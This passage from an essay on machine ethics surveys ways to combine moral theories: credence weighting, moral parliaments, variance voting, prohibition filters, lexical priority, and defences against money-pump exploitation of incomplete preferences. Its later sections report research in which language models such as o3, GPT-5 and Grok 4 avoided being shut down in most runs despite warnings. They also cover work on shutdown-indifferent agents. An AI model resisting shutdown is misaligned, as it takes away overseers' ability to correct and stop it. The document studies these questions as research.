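On the original scales, diverting the trolley wins. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten doesn't change which action is better under that theory, or by what proportion, but it changes the winner. Doing nothing wins with the larger deontological scores, and pushing the man wins with the larger utilitarian scores (−7 against −10.5 and −50). Nobody knows how to convert a broken rule into units of harm, so the result may depend mainly on an arbitrary choice of units. A theory with very large scores can also decide the outcome even when hardly anyone believes it.

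A machine can avoid comparing units by choosing actions through a vote among the theories. In 2009, Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. Ecoffet and Lehman developed two methods based on proportional influence and tested them on agents in simple grid worlds.

In the first, Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and has a fixed number of votes. The program learns to use its votes to get what its theory recommends, and the method multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. In a single trolley problem, each program used all its votes on the action its theory favoured. The theory with the higher credence therefore won however many people were in danger, and the agent almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. When the agent faced two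 trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve, the programs saved some votes if the first problem was less serious.

The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to have the same typical spread, then weights them by credence. It doesn't let the programs vote tactically. Agents using this method chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and put more weight on utilitarianism when more people were in danger.

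But an option that neither theory supports can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a huge number of people, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. To see the effect in a single decision, suppose that the agent can divert the trolley from ten people towards one, and that utilitarianism has a credence of 60%. (The actual method measures the spread over many situations.)

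| | Utilitarian lead for diverting | Deontological lead for doing nothing | Result after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | 2.00 | 2.00 | divert (1.20 against 0.80) |
| With the button | 0.065 | 0.222 | do nothing (0.089 against 0.039) |

The button stretches the utilitarian scale much more than the deontological one, so the difference between ten people and one looks tiny. The agent therefore lets ten people be hit, even though it would never press the button. Nash voting avoided this problem, so each method has faults that the other doesn't.

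The more recent *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) adjusts the credences to the situation. In its example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that dozens of people may need. Whether the insulin would save more lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, and the robot has little time to work that out. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

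If credences in the theories can differ between actions, the robot may reject an action that every theory ranks higher. In an invented example, utilitarianism scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 9, while a second theory scores them at 2 and 1. For the patient, the robot gives the theories equal credence, so the total is 5. For the insulin, it gives utilitarianism 10% and the second theory 90%, so the total is 2.8 and the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. But the reversal happens only because the utilitarian scores are larger than the other theory's, so the problem of units remains.

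Eckersley argues that neither weighted theories nor a parliament escapes the impossibility theorems, since either method can still end in a single ranking.

### Forbidding some actions first

A machine can use prohibitions as a filter, removing every forbidden action before it ranks the rest, so a high score can't bring a forbidden action back. In the ranking of 1,000 actions that put poisoning a town's water at the top, a ban on poisoning people would have blocked that action even if nobody had found the mistake. But a filter stops only what its designers thought to forbid, so the same ban would not stop the machine from reading a care-home resident's diary aloud.

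Benavoli and colleagues get a similar effect by giving some instructions lexical priority. The machine first compares actions by whether they obey the instruction, and uses other benefits only to break ties. No amount of benefit can then make up for disobedience, whereas enough small benefits can always outweigh a fixed penalty. They apply this to an order to shut down, and suggest that developers' instructions could have the same priority over users' requests. The result can still be a total ordering, so lexical priority alone doesn't avoid the theorems.

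A filter fails if every option is forbidden. Suppose the rescue boat must never abandon a person it could save, and there are people on two roofs but time to reach only one. Whatever it does breaks the rule. The designer could rank the violations by how serious they are, but this means relying on a ranking in the cases where people are most likely to disagree. The designer could instead forbid only harmful actions, so that doing nothing is always allowed, but then the boat would be allowed to stay at the dock while everyone drowned.

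Risk is another problem, because almost any trip has some chance of killing a swimmer. If the ban covers every risk of death, the boat can almost never leave. Suppose it covers only risks above one in a thousand, and each of two trips has a risk of 0.8 in a thousand. The boat may make either trip, but a plan to make both has a risk of about 1.6 in a thousand and is forbidden. The verdict depends on whether the program checks each trip separately or the whole plan. Giving safety lexical priority doesn't help much either, because the machine would accept any cost or delay to reduce the risk of death by one in a billion.

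A prohibition on a language model may be only a sentence in its instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that this instruction took priority over any other, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

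According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the developer's message that is supposed to take precedence over the user's. The models may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted, since a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Either way, stating that a rule has priority doesn't guarantee that a model will give it priority. A filter in separate code avoids this problem, but it has to recognise forbidden actions reliably.

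### Trading down step by step

The main theoretical objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit them. Suppose a machine runs a program that teaches two people to read and gives them a dictionary. It ranks this above the same program without the dictionary, but can't compare either version with a health program that helps two people reach the age of sixty. If someone offers it the health program in exchange for the reading program, the machine may accept, since it doesn't rank what it gives up any higher. If they then offer to exchange the health program for the reading program without the dictionary, it may accept again for the same reason, and so lose the dictionary without getting anything in return.

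Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, acknowledges that this trick isn't reliable, because the machine may also refuse either trade. A cautious machine could look ahead and refuse the first one, since accepting might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. But Gustafsson shows how to exploit that caution. Suppose the machine starts with a reading program that has two dictionaries, and knows that it will receive these offers in order until it accepts one:

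| Offer | What the machine gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | the reading program with one dictionary |
| 2 | the reading program with no dictionary |
| 3 | the health program with a small extra benefit |
| 4 | the health program without the extra benefit |

The machine works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, it might accept or refuse, because it can't compare the health program with the reading program. If it refuses offer 3, it could therefore end up with the health program without the extra benefit, and it can't end up with anything it ranks above the version with the benefit. So it would accept offer 3. At offer 2, it is then choosing between the reading program with no dictionary and the better health program, and it might choose either. If it refuses offer 1, it could therefore lose both dictionaries, and it can't end up with anything it ranks above keeping one. So it accepts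 offer 1 and loses a dictionary, although it could have kept both by refusing every offer.

Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that a machine can avoid all such losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the first example, a machine that has given up the dictionary version will not accept the version without the dictionary. In the second, a machine that has refused offer 3 will not accept offer 4, so it can safely refuse everything and keep both dictionaries.

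Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the machine act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the machine has turned down W. The policy now rules out X because X is worse than W, and leaves only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than W. Turning down W could therefore lead only to something worse than W, and a machine that looked ahead would not have turned it down.

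Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, which *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* calls the critical assumption. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that an option already given up is a sunk cost, so it should not affect what the agent does next. This may be a good argument about rationality, but it doesn't show that Thornley's policy would fail to protect a machine. Designers can make a machine keep a record of what it has turned down, whether or not a perfectly rational agent would consult one.

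The policy has practical limits. A chatbot that forgets each conversation can't follow it in the next one. If the machine gives up two dictionaries for the health program, which then unexpectedly closes, the policy forbids it to accept a reading program with one dictionary or with none. A designer would need an exception for such cases. Over many trades, the record may also rule out so many options that the machine behaves much as if it had a complete ranking, but one that depends on the order in which the offers arrived.

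The philosophical case against gaps in an ordering is also weaker than it may seem. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) analyses cases like the dictionary example and concludes that they need not be a problem for rational choice.

Researchers have trained simple agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences, though for safety rather than ethics. Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if its shutdown button stayed unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent that has no preference between shorter and longer runs lacks that motive. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in grid worlds to have preferences only between runs of the same length, and that the agents performed almost as well as possible. Thorstad argues that such designs would nevertheless greatly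 reduce performance. Grid worlds are a very limited test, and the designers could define the gaps exactly, by run length. For moral choices, designers would first have to find out which pairs of options people can't rank.
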